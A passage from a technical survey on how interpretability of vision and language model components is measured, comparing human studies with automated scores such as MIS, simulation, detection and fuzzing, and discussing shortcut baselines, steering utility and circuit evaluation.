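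Experiments with people have found no such relation between accuracy and interpretability when photographs served as references, but they may have been too small to detect it. Zimmermann and colleagues designed their comparison of nine models to detect gaps of ten percentage points, but the full range of the 835 averages is only 11 points. With nine models, a correlation must also be larger than about 0.67 in absolute value to be significant. Colin and colleagues found a correlation of −0.48 between accuracy and localizability, which was not significant but is almost the same as the MIS result. The similarity could be a coincidence, since their study used a different task and tested SAE features, but the human studies don't contradict the MIS result.

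Many of the 835 models also share a design or a training set, so they are not independent evidence, and a few families of models could account for much of the correlation.

The 2023 human study also found that depth mattered little in most models. MIS scores, however, start high, fall over the first fifth of a network, rise steadily after that and drop again in the last tenth. The correlation between depth and score was about 0.85 for convolutional and linear layers, but the researchers calculated it from the averages of 30 groups of layers. Averaging removes most of the variation between layers and units, so the averages can show a strong trend even when a sample of about 80 units shows a weak one.

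An automated score also makes it easier to compare units with SAE features. In one GoogLeNet layer whose units already averaged 0.91, SAEs did not clearly improve the score, and standard and Gated SAEs scored about equally well. In a less interpretable layer of a ResNet-50, the average rose from 0.854 for the units to as much as 0.922 for an SAE with ten times as many features. This agrees with the human experiments in which people found ResNet-50's dictionary features easier to match than its units. Klindt and colleagues had also found SAE directions clearer than units using their earlier similarity index, but the directions they got by grouping activation patterns scored even higher.

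### Measuring whether pictures share a theme

Some measures skip the query images and ask only whether the pictures that activate a component resemble one another. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, crop a unit's top photographs to the parts that matter for its activation and turn the crops into embeddings $v_1,\dots,v_n$. They define the unit's clarity as the average similarity over all pairs:

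$$\text{clarity} = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i \ne j}\cos(v_i, v_j)$$

Suppose any two cat pictures have a similarity of 0.7, any two car pictures also have 0.7, and a cat picture and a car picture have 0.1. A unit with ten cat pictures then has a clarity of 0.7, and one with five cats and five cars has a clarity of about 0.37. Dreyer and colleagues use a measure called polysemanticity to tell such a mixed unit from one whose pictures have nothing in common. They sort the unit's pictures into two clusters and subtract the similarity between the clusters from 1.

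More than 218 online participants took part in studies of three computed measures: clarity, polysemanticity and the similarity between two units. For clarity, they chose the clearer of two sets of pictures and rated how clear a set was. For polysemanticity, they said whether a set had one theme, two, more or none. For similarity, they saw three groups of ten pictures, two from the same unit and one from another, and picked the odd one out. The measures correlated with people's answers at more than 0.74. Most of these answers are opinions about pictures already on the screen, so the studies support the measures as predictors of how clear a unit looks. They don't test whether people can predict how a unit will respond to a new picture.

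The odd-one-out question has a correct answer, which people found 85.6% of the time and a program that compared the embeddings found more than 97% of the time. Dreyer and colleagues had already dropped 49 of the 108 sets of answers in this study, including all those with an accuracy below 55%, so the 85.6% describes the better participants. They also dropped sets in which people's confidence did not fall as expected when the groups looked more alike, which may have raised the correlations they report. They suggest that embeddings may be more reliable than people at this task, though they concede that online workers often hurry. If the difference is real, the program would count some units as distinct that people confuse, which is a problem for a measure of human understanding.

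Issa, Liu and Klindt (2026), in *AutoPsych*, turn the odd-one-out task into two automated benchmarks, using DreamSim and LPIPS in place of participants. One measures whether the inputs that activate a unit or SAE feature look consistent. The other compares units to estimate how many distinct concepts they cover. The second benchmark is useful because a dictionary of 1,000 near-identical dog features could do very well on the first. The abstract of this conference poster gives no comparison with human answers. LPIPS had predicted people's scores on single units rather poorly in the matching task, so the choice between the two similarity measures could matter.

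Different computed measures can also lead to opposite conclusions. Dreyer and colleagues found that a more accurate ResNet-50, trained more extensively than the standard one, had clearer units, whereas the MIS fell during most of training. The results probably differ because Dreyer and colleagues examined only the layer before the output, where long training makes units specific to single classes, while the MIS averages covered nearly all layers. For SAEs trained on vision models, *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* reports that standard measures of reconstruction and interpretability were at most moderately correlated, apart from three pairs, so they cannot all be good substitutes for the same human test.

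AI models can also give ratings directly. In a blinded study in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), four people, GPT-5.4 and a small Gemini model rated synthetic images for 100 SAE features. The people and both AI models rated the same one of three image-making methods highest. But raters can agree on the best of three methods even if they rate individual features quite differently.

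### Language models as intruder detectors

For text, Paulo and Belrose did the intruder task themselves and also gave it to language models. The best substitute for human judges was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, whose accuracy over 56 SAE features had a rank correlation of 0.85 with people's. On the 40 features that two people judged, its correlations with them were 0.86 and 0.69. The difference may be partly luck, because that set had so few trials per feature.

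The table compares substitutes for people in both kinds of task, using the ordinary correlation between the substitutes' scores and people's scores for each unit or feature.

| Task | Substitute | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| Matching images | DreamSim | 0.80 |
| Matching images | DISTS | 0.70 |
| Matching images | LPIPS | 0.50 |
| Finding the odd passage | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.84 |
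| Finding the odd passage | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.83 |
| Finding the odd passage | QwQ 32B | 0.78 |
| Finding the odd passage | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.77 |
| Finding the odd passage | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64 |
| Comparing passage embeddings | Small embedding model | 0.48 |

Even a perfect substitute would not reach 1 on the text task, because people judged most features in only 10 to 20 trials. If the features' true scores have a standard deviation of 25 points, the noise ceiling is about 0.92. Claude's 0.84 is fairly close to that, but the language models agreed even more closely with one another, at up to 0.91. This is partly because each model had many more trials per feature than people did, which reduces noise. The models may also share tendencies that people lack, in which case averaging several of them would not bring the result closer to people's judgments.

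People mostly scored higher than Claude. Paulo and Belrose welcome this because it suggests that the model was not relying on convoluted patterns that people could not see. So a high score from such a model is a fairly safe sign that people will understand the feature, while a low score is less informative. Language models have improved greatly since 2024, and a newer one might outperform people, as the embeddings did in the odd-one-out task. Researchers who switch to a stronger model therefore need to repeat the comparison with people, since a higher score could mean that only the model understands the feature.

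Using language models as participants also let the researchers run a variant in which all five passages activate the feature and the intruder differs only in how strongly it does so. Llama 3.1 70B found a passage from the weakest band among four from the strongest 51% of the time. When it had to find a strong passage among weak ones, it was right about 13% of the time, below the 20% expected from guessing. The strong passage is presumably the clearest example of the feature, so it looks least like an intruder. Most features in these SAEs therefore don't simply switch on and off for a single concept. If they did, passages from different bands would look alike, and the model would score 20% in both cases.

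The method that needed the least compute used a small embedding model with 22 million parameters and almost the same arithmetic as the MIS. It measured whether a new passage was closer to activating passages than to others, and its scores correlated with people's at only 0.48. Only a highlighted word or two connects the passages in the earlier example of a postponement feature, and an ordinary embedding model has not learned what the highlighting means. The image version partly avoids this problem because the units in that test are averages over a whole picture.

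### Copying the flaws of the task

If a program gives the same answers as people, it will also do well wherever people do well for the wrong reasons. For the MIS, rearranging the formula makes this visible:

$$\Delta_+ - \Delta_- = \underbrace{s(q^+,E^+) - s(q^-,E^+)}_{\text{matching the strong references}} + \underbrace{s(q^-,E^-) - s(q^+,E^-)}_{\text{matching the weak references}}$$

The second part, choosing by elimination, has the same weight as the first. In the poodle and bridge example, the two parts are 0.37 and 0.25. Replacing the nine dogs with photographs that reveal nothing about the unit reduces the first part to about zero, but the second stays at 0.25, so the program still has an 83% chance of being right (dividing by 0.16, as before).

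The similarities in that example are invented, so 83% is not an estimate for real units. In the control experiment by Colin and colleagues, people who had to rely on elimination did 6.4 points better on a ResNet-50 than on a vision transformer. That difference is more than half of the 11-point range of the MIS across 835 models, so some of the ranking could reflect how much the weak references reveal. Subtracting a score obtained without an explanation, as Barez and colleagues propose, would not solve this, because without references the program has nothing to compare and scores exactly 50% on every unit. The right baseline would use the real weak references with uninformative strong ones, and running this control on a program takes almost no compute.

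If a unit's top photographs all show whole birds, neither people nor DreamSim can tell from them whether the unit detects feathers or birds. A person can form a hypothesis about the unit, and a later test might show that it is wrong. DreamSim only compares images, so a high MIS means only that pictures at the same end of the unit's activation range look alike.

Even an untrained network scores above chance on the MIS, apparently because many of its units respond to colour. A score above 50% therefore does not necessarily mean that a network has learned anything. People could probably pass the same trials, so the score is not an error.

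A similar problem affected a score for language models in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023). The score measured whether the words associated with a direction in the model's weights formed a coherent group. When the researchers used a new method to translate directions into words, the scores rose even for randomly generated matrices. Without the random matrices as a control, the new method would have seemed far more useful than it was. Most of the directions were no more interpretable than random ones.

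### Training a model to score well

In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues hoped that an automated measure would let researchers train models to be interpretable. The paper on the MIS begins with the same idea, that "whatever we can measure at scale, we can optimize". The MIS can't yet serve directly as a training target, because training relies on a score that changes gradually with the weights. The MIS depends on which photographs rank highest, and that changes abruptly. Its developers call for a smooth approximation.

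*Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* also warns that people might design models that score very well on the metric while their inner workings remain obscure. This would be most dangerous if users trusted such a model because of its score.

The score for one unit uses the 200 images that activate it most and the 200 that activate it least, together about one in 3,200 of the ImageNet training images. Training could make those 400 images consistent and leave the unit's response to all the others as confusing as before. In ordinary models, people's accuracy already falls sharply on less extreme images, and Geirhos and colleagues have shown that a network can behave quite differently at extreme activations without losing accuracy. The MIS can also use less extreme query images, and including them in training would partly fix this problem.

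Training could also raise the score by making units simpler. The ResNet-50 had its highest average score after one pass through the data, when it was still a poor classifier. Training for a higher score might therefore bring back colour detectors and leave the harder parts of the computation to combinations of units, which the score doesn't measure.

Researchers can optimise a score less strongly by using it only to choose among training methods. Dreyer and colleagues found that dropout, which switches off random units during training, made the units of one network clearer but also more redundant. Measuring only clarity would have missed the redundancy. Penalising large activations improved all of their measures. They did not report testing the resulting networks with people, so the penalty may have improved the measures more than it improved human understanding.

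The forward test with 236 participants gives some evidence that the MIS remains reliable under mild optimisation, in this case selecting the 42 highest-scoring units from roughly 7,000 in GoogLeNet. People did find those units easy. But GoogLeNet was not trained to raise its MIS. A network trained to do so would need new tests with people, preferably on a task the score does not imitate, such as predicting the effect of covering part of an image.

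## Scoring written descriptions, by people and by language models

The MIS and similar measures show whether the inputs that activate a component look alike, but they don't describe what those inputs have in common. Researchers need descriptions to search a dictionary for a particular feature or to label the parts of a circuit. Early programs picked each description from a fixed list of labelled concepts, while many later ones have a language model write it freely. These programs can describe every unit in a model, so researchers need to check which descriptions are true.

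### Why fitting the top images is not enough

In most studies, people see the images that most activate a unit next to a description and rate how well the two match. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, point out that such ratings measure only recall, the share of activating inputs that the description fits. The ratings don't measure precision, the share of inputs fitting the description that activate the unit.

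Suppose a collection of 50,000 photographs includes 6,000 of dogs, and a unit activates only on the 250 that show spaniels. All of its top images show dogs, so raters will agree that "dog" fits, even though 96% of the dog photographs do not activate the unit.

| Description | Photographs it fits | Recall | Precision | Correlation with the unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal | 20,000 | 100% | 1% | 0.09 |
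| Dog | 6,000 | 100% | 4% | 0.19 |
| Spaniel | 250 | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| Cocker spaniel | 50 | 20% | 100% | 0.45 |

Raters who see only the top images have no reason to mark "dog" or even "animal" as wrong. If the nine strongest images happen to show cocker spaniels, they will also accept "cocker spaniel", even though that description misses 80% of the photographs that activate the unit. The correlation in the last column covers the whole collection, so it is lower for descriptions that are too broad or too narrow.

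### One neuron, several meanings

Top examples also depend on which collection of text the researcher searches. For *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues ran about 625,000 sentences through BERT, an early language model. The sentences came from questions on the website Quora, two samples of Wikipedia and a set of novels. BERT's last layer represents each sentence by 768 numbers, and the researchers treated each number as a neuron.

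In the Quora data, the top sentences for neuron 221 were questions about what various songs mean. In one of the Wikipedia samples, they began with dates and described events such as an air battle in 1940. In the novels, several were about people taking things out of a bag or pocket. Anyone who had looked at only one collection would have described the neuron confidently, but differently from someone who had looked at another.

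To find out how common this was, two annotators looked for a pattern in each set of ten sentences. They knew which collection a set came from, but not whether it contained top sentences or random ones. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets of top sentences, compared with 14% of the random sets. On average, a neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections.

The annotators also judged top sentences for random directions, which mix all 768 neurons in arbitrary proportions, and both annotators found a pattern in 82% of those sets. A clear pattern in the top sentences is therefore not evidence that a neuron is special. Bolukbasi and colleagues explain this partly by how BERT arranges sentences. Those on similar subjects lie close together in activation space, and each collection occupies its own region. As a result, the sentences furthest along any direction are often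 neighbours with a common theme, and another collection has different sentences at its edge.

The study covered only 25 neurons and 33 random directions, and it predates SAEs for language models, so it can't show how often SAE features mislead people in the same way. But its advice to test a description on several collections applies to any component, because a description with perfect recall on one collection can fail on another. For example, "questions about songs" doesn't describe the Wikipedia sentences that activate neuron 221.

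### Labelling images from the whole range

Oikarinen and colleagues measure how well a description matches a unit across a whole collection of $N$ images. If $a_i$ is the unit's activation on image $i$ and $c_i$ is the probability that the description applies to it, the score is the ordinary correlation

$$\rho = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{(a_i-\mu_a)(c_i-\mu_c)}{\sigma_a\,\sigma_c}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of each quantity. The network supplies the activations and people supply the labels. Raters see 15 images at a time and select all those that contain, for example, a ground beetle. They don't see the activations or learn which method wrote the description, so they can't favour a method. They also don't need to understand the unit. They contribute only their knowledge of what the words mean, and the calculation tests whether the unit responds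 accordingly.

At 0.4 cents per label, having three people label all 50,000 images would cost $600 per description. A random sample is cheaper but usually misses rare concepts. If 50 of the images show ground beetles, a random sample of 90 has a 91% chance of including none of them.

The researchers therefore use importance sampling, which selects images more often if they are likely to affect the correlation. These are mainly images that activate the unit strongly and probably contain the concept. SigLIP, a model that matches images with text, roughly estimates which images contain it. To keep the correlation estimate fair, the researchers weight each image in inverse proportion to its chance of selection, so an image with 20 times the usual chance gets a twentieth of the usual weight. In tests, this method needed about a thirtieth as many labels as random sampling to reach the same accuracy.

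Raters also make mistakes. In a trial with five units and clear concepts such as "lizard", 13% of the labels were wrong. If ten out of 1,000 images showed lizards, a rater with that error rate would mark about nine of them, along with about 129 other images. A majority vote of three such raters would still accept about 46 images without a lizard.

Bayes' rule takes the rarity of the concept into account. If a share $\pi$ of images contain the concept, raters err independently at rate $\eta$, and $k$ out of $m$ raters say yes, then

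$$P(\text{present}) = \frac{\pi(1-\eta)^k\eta^{m-k}}{\pi(1-\eta)^k\eta^{m-k} + (1-\pi)\,\eta^k(1-\eta)^{m-k}}$$

With $\pi = 0.01$ and $\eta = 0.13$, two yes votes out of three give a probability of 0.00098 / (0.00098 + 0.01456), or about 6%, that the correct answer is yes. Three out of three give 0.00659 / (0.00659 + 0.00218), or about 75%. A majority vote would treat both results as a definite yes.

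Oikarinen and colleagues report that Bayesian pooling reduces the number of ratings needed by a factor of about five. That reduction depends on replacing the fixed 1% prior with SigLIP's estimate for each image. For example, if SigLIP estimates a 50% probability that an image shows a lizard, two votes out of three raise the probability to 87%. With the fixed prior, pooling performed about as well as a majority vote, so most of the reduction comes from adding SigLIP's estimates to the human ratings. The formula assumes that raters err independently, but people who don't know what a ground beetle looks like may all make the same mistake.

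### Which descriptions won

In the 2025 study, raters judged descriptions of 100 random units from a ResNet-50 and 100 from a vision transformer. Five programs had each described every unit with a single concept. Two of them, MAIA and Describe-and-Dissect, use language models, and MAIA can also edit images and test how the unit responds to them. The table gives the average correlations, first when the pooling uses the fixed 1% and then when it uses SigLIP's estimates.

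| Method | ResNet-50, fixed 1% | ResNet-50, SigLIP | Transformer, fixed 1% | Transformer, SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.178 | 0.211 | 0.151 | 0.238 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.150 | 0.182 | 0.123 | 0.186 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.158 | 0.166 | 0.067 | 0.090 |
| INVERT | 0.126 | 0.164 | 0.077 | 0.121 |
| MAIA | 0.122 | 0.131 | 0.094 | 0.152 |

Linear Explanations came first in every column. Oikarinen and colleagues think this is because it is the only method that chooses a description to match the whole range of activations. The methods based on language models rely mainly on the top images, which can make their descriptions too specific. The quality of these descriptions also varied more from unit to unit.

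The lead is uncertain because, with the fixed 1%, it is only a little over one standard error for each network, although comparing the methods unit by unit would be more precise. The lead grows when SigLIP contributes to the labels, but the winning method also uses SigLIP to find its descriptions, so this comparison may favour it. A correlation of 0.24 means that the description accounts for only about 6% of the variation in activation. Part of the shortfall is unavoidable, because a yes-or-no label can't match graded activations and rating errors lower the correlation further, but one concept evidently still leaves out most of what these units do.

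Descriptions that combine concepts, such as "2.7 × dog + 1.5 × cat", did better in an automated test than descriptions with one concept. For the transformer, the best method's correlation rose from 0.30 with one concept to 0.35 with about two. The longer descriptions are more accurate but harder to understand, and no human raters evaluated them.

The 2025 study collected two ratings on each of 90 images per description and cost $720 in total. The researchers estimated that equally accurate results would have cost $108,000 without their two methods. For the later version, *Beyond Top Activations* (2026), they collected three ratings on each of 180 images, at about $2.20 per description. They expected the estimated correlations to be off by 20% to 25% on average. In the 2025 version, they had predicted errors of 12% to 16% with a third as many ratings, so that prediction was probably too optimistic.

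### Having a language model make the predictions

A language model can also do the raters' work. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to describe the neurons of GPT-2 and introduced a score called simulation. One model, the explainer, is given passages with a neuron's activations and writes a short description. Another, the simulator, uses only the description to predict the activation on every token of further passages. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations over all tokens. If the description is "words about postponement", the simulator should predict a high value for "delayed" in "Fog delayed her flight" and low values for the other words.

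Predicting a number for every token takes a lot of computation, so later researchers introduced two yes-or-no tests. In detection, a judge reads the description and an unmarked passage, and says whether the component activates anywhere in it. In fuzzing, some tokens in the passage are marked, and the judge says whether they match the description. A description such as "travel problems" might pass detection on the sentence about fog but should fail fuzzing when only "delayed" is marked, because that word need not concern travel. Both tests are versions of forward simulation with a language model as the participant. EleutherAI, a research group that maintains an open-source package for these tests, also tried different instructions for the explainer. In one version, the explainer lists the activating tokens, looks for shared properties and notes which next words the neuron promotes before writing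 the description.

Bills and colleagues hired contractors to write and evaluate descriptions. OpenAI, where the researchers worked, reported that descriptions from more capable models scored higher, but that GPT-4 still wrote worse descriptions than people did. Asking GPT-4 to think of counterexamples and revise its description raised the scores. According to Bau Lab's course notes, *Automated Interpretability*, people preferred the descriptions with higher scores. This gives some support to simulation as a scoring method, but people can prefer a description without being able to predict anything from it.

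A stricter test gave worse results for the same descriptions. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) treated each description as a claim that a neuron activates on all texts that refer to a concept and on no others, so the test measured both recall and precision. Even the descriptions in which GPT-4 was most confident had high error rates. The researchers also intervened on the neurons to see whether they played the causal role that the descriptions implied, and found little effect.

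For images, Oikarinen and colleagues compared their human ratings with an automated simulation by SigLIP. For the transformer, both ranked the five methods in the same order, even with the fixed 1%. For the ResNet-50 with the fixed 1%, Describe-and-Dissect moved from fourth place to second. The agreement is encouraging, but SigLIP had also helped choose the images that people labelled, so the two rankings are not fully independent.

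### Three annotators and GPT-5-mini

Newer language models agree closely with people on the detection task. In *C2R*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5-mini to judge SAE features from Gemma-2-2B, a small open model. They checked it against three people recruited at their university. For each of 30 features, the annotators looked at highlighted passages, wrote a description, and predicted which of 15 new passages would activate the feature.

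On average, an annotator agreed with GPT-5-mini on 97.3% of the passages. The correlation between an annotator's scores for each feature and GPT-5-mini's ranged from 0.63 to 0.86, with an average of 0.74.

Agreement on single passages is high even allowing for chance. In the paper's printed example, about a third of the passages fit the description, so someone who always answered "no" would agree with a careful judge only about two thirds of the time.

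The correlation is lower because the features' scores hardly differ. On the study's SAEs, GPT-5-mini typically got about 14 of the 15 passages right, so one disagreement changes a feature's rank a lot. Each annotator disagreed with GPT-5-mini on only about 12 of 450 answers. With 30 features, the 95% confidence interval around 0.74 runs from about 0.52 to 0.87. GPT-5-mini can therefore stand in for people in judging whether most features of an SAE are easy to describe, but the evidence that it ranks individual features as people do is weaker.

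The annotators wrote their own descriptions, so the study doesn't test whether people can use descriptions written by a language model. Bouchacourt and Brison's clinicians used such descriptions, but only for features that had already scored well in automatic tests. Ideally, people and the judge would receive the same descriptions, including some false ones, and passages chosen to expose the errors.

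*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (Mendoza-Smith, 2026) also reports a correlation of 0.74, but between two language models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, which rated how coherent features were. That correlation doesn't show whether their ratings match people's, since the models may agree because they make the same mistakes.

### What yes-or-no answers miss

*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) describes a feature that responds to mentions of Socrates and to mentions of Los Angeles, but activates on only 0.01% of tokens. A random set of test passages will probably contain neither. A judge given only the description "mentions of Socrates" will then answer "no" every time and get a perfect score, although the description misses half of the feature. Including activating passages on purpose, as fuzzing tests usually do, prevents this failure. But if all of those passages mention Socrates,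 the score will still be too high.

A yes-or-no test also can't check what a description implies about how strongly a feature activates. Zhang and Wang give the judge three passages, one each from the low, middle and high ranges of a feature's activations, and ask for the correct order. Random guessing succeeds one time in six. They tested this on 80 synthetic features, each with a correct description and a false one that swapped what causes high and middle activation. The ranking test scored the correct description higher for all 80 features. A test in which the judge predicted activation on a numerical scale did so for 67 features, and yes-or-no tests did so for at most 22.

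The ranking test therefore covers moderate activations, as the harder versions of the image-matching task did. Zhang and Wang used no human participants, so nobody knows how well people would rank three passages using a description.

### Scoring well without reading the description

A judge may also work out the right answers from how the test was built. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring SAE features. For 500 random features of GPT-2 small, most activating passages were 17 tokens long, with the strongest activation on the ninth token. That token was therefore nearly always marked in activating passages and rarely in the others.

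Chen wrote a rule that ignores both the text and the description and answers "yes" whenever the ninth token is marked. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on activating and non-activating passages, was 97.9%, compared with 83.8% for the language models that had taken the test. A second rule, which only counted the marked tokens, reached 96.9%. Neuronpedia doesn't store which tokens were marked, so Chen had to reconstruct the marks from the program's code. If the marks in non-activating passages were instead placed at random, the first rule would score 88.0%, which is not clearly better than the language models. The counting rule would be unaffected because it doesn't depend on where the marks fall.

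The order of passages in the simulation data provides a different clue. OpenAI's files list each neuron's five most activating passages first. Predicting activation on every token of those five passages, and none elsewhere, gave an average correlation of 0.227 on 400 neurons, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulations. GPT-4 never saw the order, so it could not have used this clue. But the comparison shows that someone can beat GPT-4's score just by separating active passages from inactive ones, without knowing which word in a passage matters.

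Chen found little sign that language models use the position of the marks. The models were usually right in the few cases where the ninth-token rule gave the wrong answer, accepting, for example, 9 or 10 of the 11 activating passages in which the ninth token was unmarked. The concern is greater for a model trained on such data. Chen trained a small network to predict activations from passages and descriptions, and it scored 0.526 on new features. The same network trained without descriptions scored 0.438, or 83% as much.

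The clues also didn't clearly change which features scored best. Chen had a commercial model called Jev simulate 49 features, first on the stored passages and then on ordinary text cut at random points. The average score fell from 0.478 to 0.331, but the feature rankings on the two sets of text had a correlation of 0.73. The two sets also differed in passage length and in how many passages activated the feature, so the clues may not explain the whole drop. When Chen gave Jev descriptions of the wrong features on the ordinary text, its score fell to 0.013, so it was evidently using the descriptions.

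Chen recommends reporting every automated score together with the score of the best rule that ignores the description. This is the same kind of baseline as testing participants who see no reference images. Experiments with people need it too, because a participant who got feedback could learn that the middle word is usually marked.

### Random networks and topic models

A description can also be accurate without showing that the model has learned anything. Chen cites a finding by Heap and colleagues that SAEs trained on transformers with random weights score well on the usual automated measures. This may be because even an untrained network responds differently to different words, so an SAE can find a feature that activates on a single word. A description such as "the word 'however'" would then be correct, and any judge could use it.

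Like the MIS on untrained networks, such a score can't show that training gave the network a concept, even though the score is not an error. To show that, researchers need to measure how much higher the trained network scores than a random one on the same measure. Bolukbasi and colleagues used random directions as a similar control, and the neurons they tested did no better.

Research on topic models had already shown the risk of replacing human judges with automated scores. Many researchers had stopped running the word intrusion task and used automated coherence, which measures how often a topic's top words occur together in a reference collection. *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* (Hoyle, Goel and colleagues, 2021) compared coherence with word intrusion and human ratings. One model scored best on coherence, but the human judgments showed no clear winner. Researchers had originally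 checked coherence against human judgments on older kinds of topic model, and it was less reliable on newer neural ones. Automated scores for SAE features could also become less reliable when the type of SAE or the judge changes.

### Whether high-scoring features are more useful

A feature can be used to steer a model by adding the feature's direction to the model's activations, so that the model writes more about the corresponding concept. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 SAEs on three language models and compared each SAE's average detection score with how well it steered. A language model gave the steered text three ratings from 0 to 2, for expressing the concept, following the instructions and reading fluently. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is zero if any rating is zero.

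SAEs with higher detection scores tended to steer somewhat better. Kendall's rank correlation was 0.30, so in about 65% of pairs the SAE with the higher detection score also steered better. The correlation was 0.54 for the sparsest SAEs, which had about 50 active features per token, and slightly but not significantly negative for those with more than 500.

Wang and colleagues then kept only the features that most changed the model's confidence in its next word. Average steering scores roughly doubled, from 0.13–0.17 to 0.29–0.40. The correlation between an SAE's detection score and its percentage gain from this selection was −0.07. The researchers conclude that interpretability has little relation to usefulness among the most effective features.

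That conclusion doesn't follow from the gains. Suppose one SAE starts with a steering score of 0.20 and another with 0.10, and selection doubles both. Their relative gains are equal, but the first still steers twice as well. To test the claim, the study would need to compare detection scores with the steering scores after selection. The study also compares whole SAEs, so it can't show whether the better-described features within one SAE steer better.

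A weak link between detection and steering is still plausible. Detection tests what activates a feature, while steering depends on the feature's effect on the output, and Liu and colleagues found that these usually differ in meaning.

The features that contribute most to a layer's activations may also be slightly harder to describe. Zhang and Wang ranked the features in more than 600 SAEs by their average share of the total feature activation. In their three-passage test, the judge ordered the passages correctly 61.8% of the time for the top quarter of features and 64.1% for the rest. The gap was about five points for TopK SAEs, but there was no gap for Gated and JumpReLU SAEs. Marks and colleagues' raters, however, found influential features easier to interpret than random ones. The two results are compatible because Marks and colleagues chose features by their effect on a particular output,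 and a feature can be strongly active without affecting that output.

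## Following circuits and using what was learned

A person may know what activates every feature in a circuit and still not know how the features together produce the model's answer. In a language model, attention heads carry information from one token to another, and layers of neurons called MLPs process each token separately. Researchers draw a circuit as a diagram in which the nodes are these parts, or neurons and features within them, and the lines show which nodes affect which. Someone who can follow the diagram should be able to predict what the model will do with a new input or after a change to one of the parts.

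### How researchers judge a circuit

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a small language model on children's stories. They then looked for the neurons that make it continue "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to" with "eat". They judged the circuit by two ratios:

$$F = \frac{P_{\text{circuit}}(\text{eat})}{P_{\text{full}}(\text{eat})}, \qquad C = \frac{P_{\text{ablated}}(\text{eat})}{P_{\text{full}}(\text{eat})}$$

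Here $P_{\text{full}}$ is the probability that the intact model gives to "eat", $P_{\text{circuit}}$ is the probability with every neuron outside the circuit set to zero, and $P_{\text{ablated}}$ is the probability with the circuit's own neurons set to zero. Faithfulness, $F$, should be close to 1, while completeness, $C$, should be close to 0 despite its name.

The intact model gave "eat" a probability of 0.98. The 11-neuron circuit reached $F = 0.95$ and $C = 0.2$, so the circuit alone gave "eat" a probability of about 0.93, and the model without the circuit still gave it about 0.20. Evidently, some neurons outside the circuit can also produce the answer.

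Researchers also report a circuit's size, because they assume people can read a small circuit more easily. Korznikov and colleagues repeated the search on 15 other prompts and reached a faithfulness of 0.95 within 50 neurons for 14 of them, with a median of 12 neurons. They also mention a 2025 study in which Gao and colleagues forced most of a transformer's weights to zero to get compact circuits that people can inspect. Barez and colleagues list human interpretability as one of five things to evaluate and call human studies a bottleneck. But the measures of human interpretability they list for circuits are descriptions of the circuit and the trade-off between sparsity and variance explained, and this trade-off again concerns size.

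None of these measures depends on what a reader understands. Korznikov and colleagues describe one of the 11 neurons as responding to a character's hunger and others as responding to words such as "something". Swapping those descriptions would leave the faithfulness, completeness and size unchanged, but the diagram would mislead readers. The researchers checked the hunger neuron separately by forcing it to a strongly negative value, which made "eat" much less likely and unrelated verbs such as "spin" more likely. A reader who understood the diagram could have predicted the drop in "eat", but the study didn't ask any readers to predict it.

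A circuit can also score well on average but fail to match what the model does on particular inputs. Researchers usually find a circuit by averaging the importance of each connection over many examples of a task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) points out that this assumes the model does the same computation on every example, so the averaged circuit can hide several different mechanisms. A reader who had learned that circuit perfectly might still predict the model's behavior wrongly on some examples.

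### The missing test with readers

A brief search of the literature found no experiment that showed people a circuit and then asked them to predict the model's behaviour, though it could have missed one.

The materials for an experiment on whether people can follow circuits already exist. The software package *CircuitKIT* (2026) draws circuits as zoomable diagrams, with the more important nodes larger. But in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues argue that current methods provide findings like "layers 7 and 9 interact together", and that a developer who wants to fix a failure needs something more specific and legible.

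In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) come closest by scoring the labels on a circuit's parts. They studied how Llama 3.1 8B answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Earlier analyses had found that models first recall Texas and then Austin. Arora and colleagues sorted the neurons into groups and described which input words drive each group and which answers it promotes. They scored each description by simulation, in which a language model uses the description to predict how strong those effects are.

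Across eight groups, descriptions of the inputs had an average correlation of 0.78 when people wrote them and 0.77 when a language model did. For the outputs, people averaged 0.65 and the language model 0.81. The language model had an advantage because the program generated several candidate descriptions and kept the highest-scoring one. The test also used a program as the reader and gave it one description at a time, so the scores don't show whether anyone could follow the route from Dallas to Texas to Austin.

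### Experts' explanations as answer keys

Explaining a circuit takes researchers a long time, so some have built AI agents to do it. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, found that comparing an agent's explanation of a circuit with an existing human one is an unreliable way to test the agent. They tried this method on six published circuit analyses.

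One task is to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". According to the published explanation, some attention heads detect the repeated name, others suppress it, and "name mover" heads copy the remaining name to the end. The agent, built on Claude Opus 4.1, ran experiments on each component and described what it did. GPT-5 then matched each description to one of the published ones.

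The agent's answers were fairly close to the experts', but a simpler system that received a fixed set of results and could not design its own experiments did about as well. Comparing only the final explanations does not measure how carefully a system investigated.

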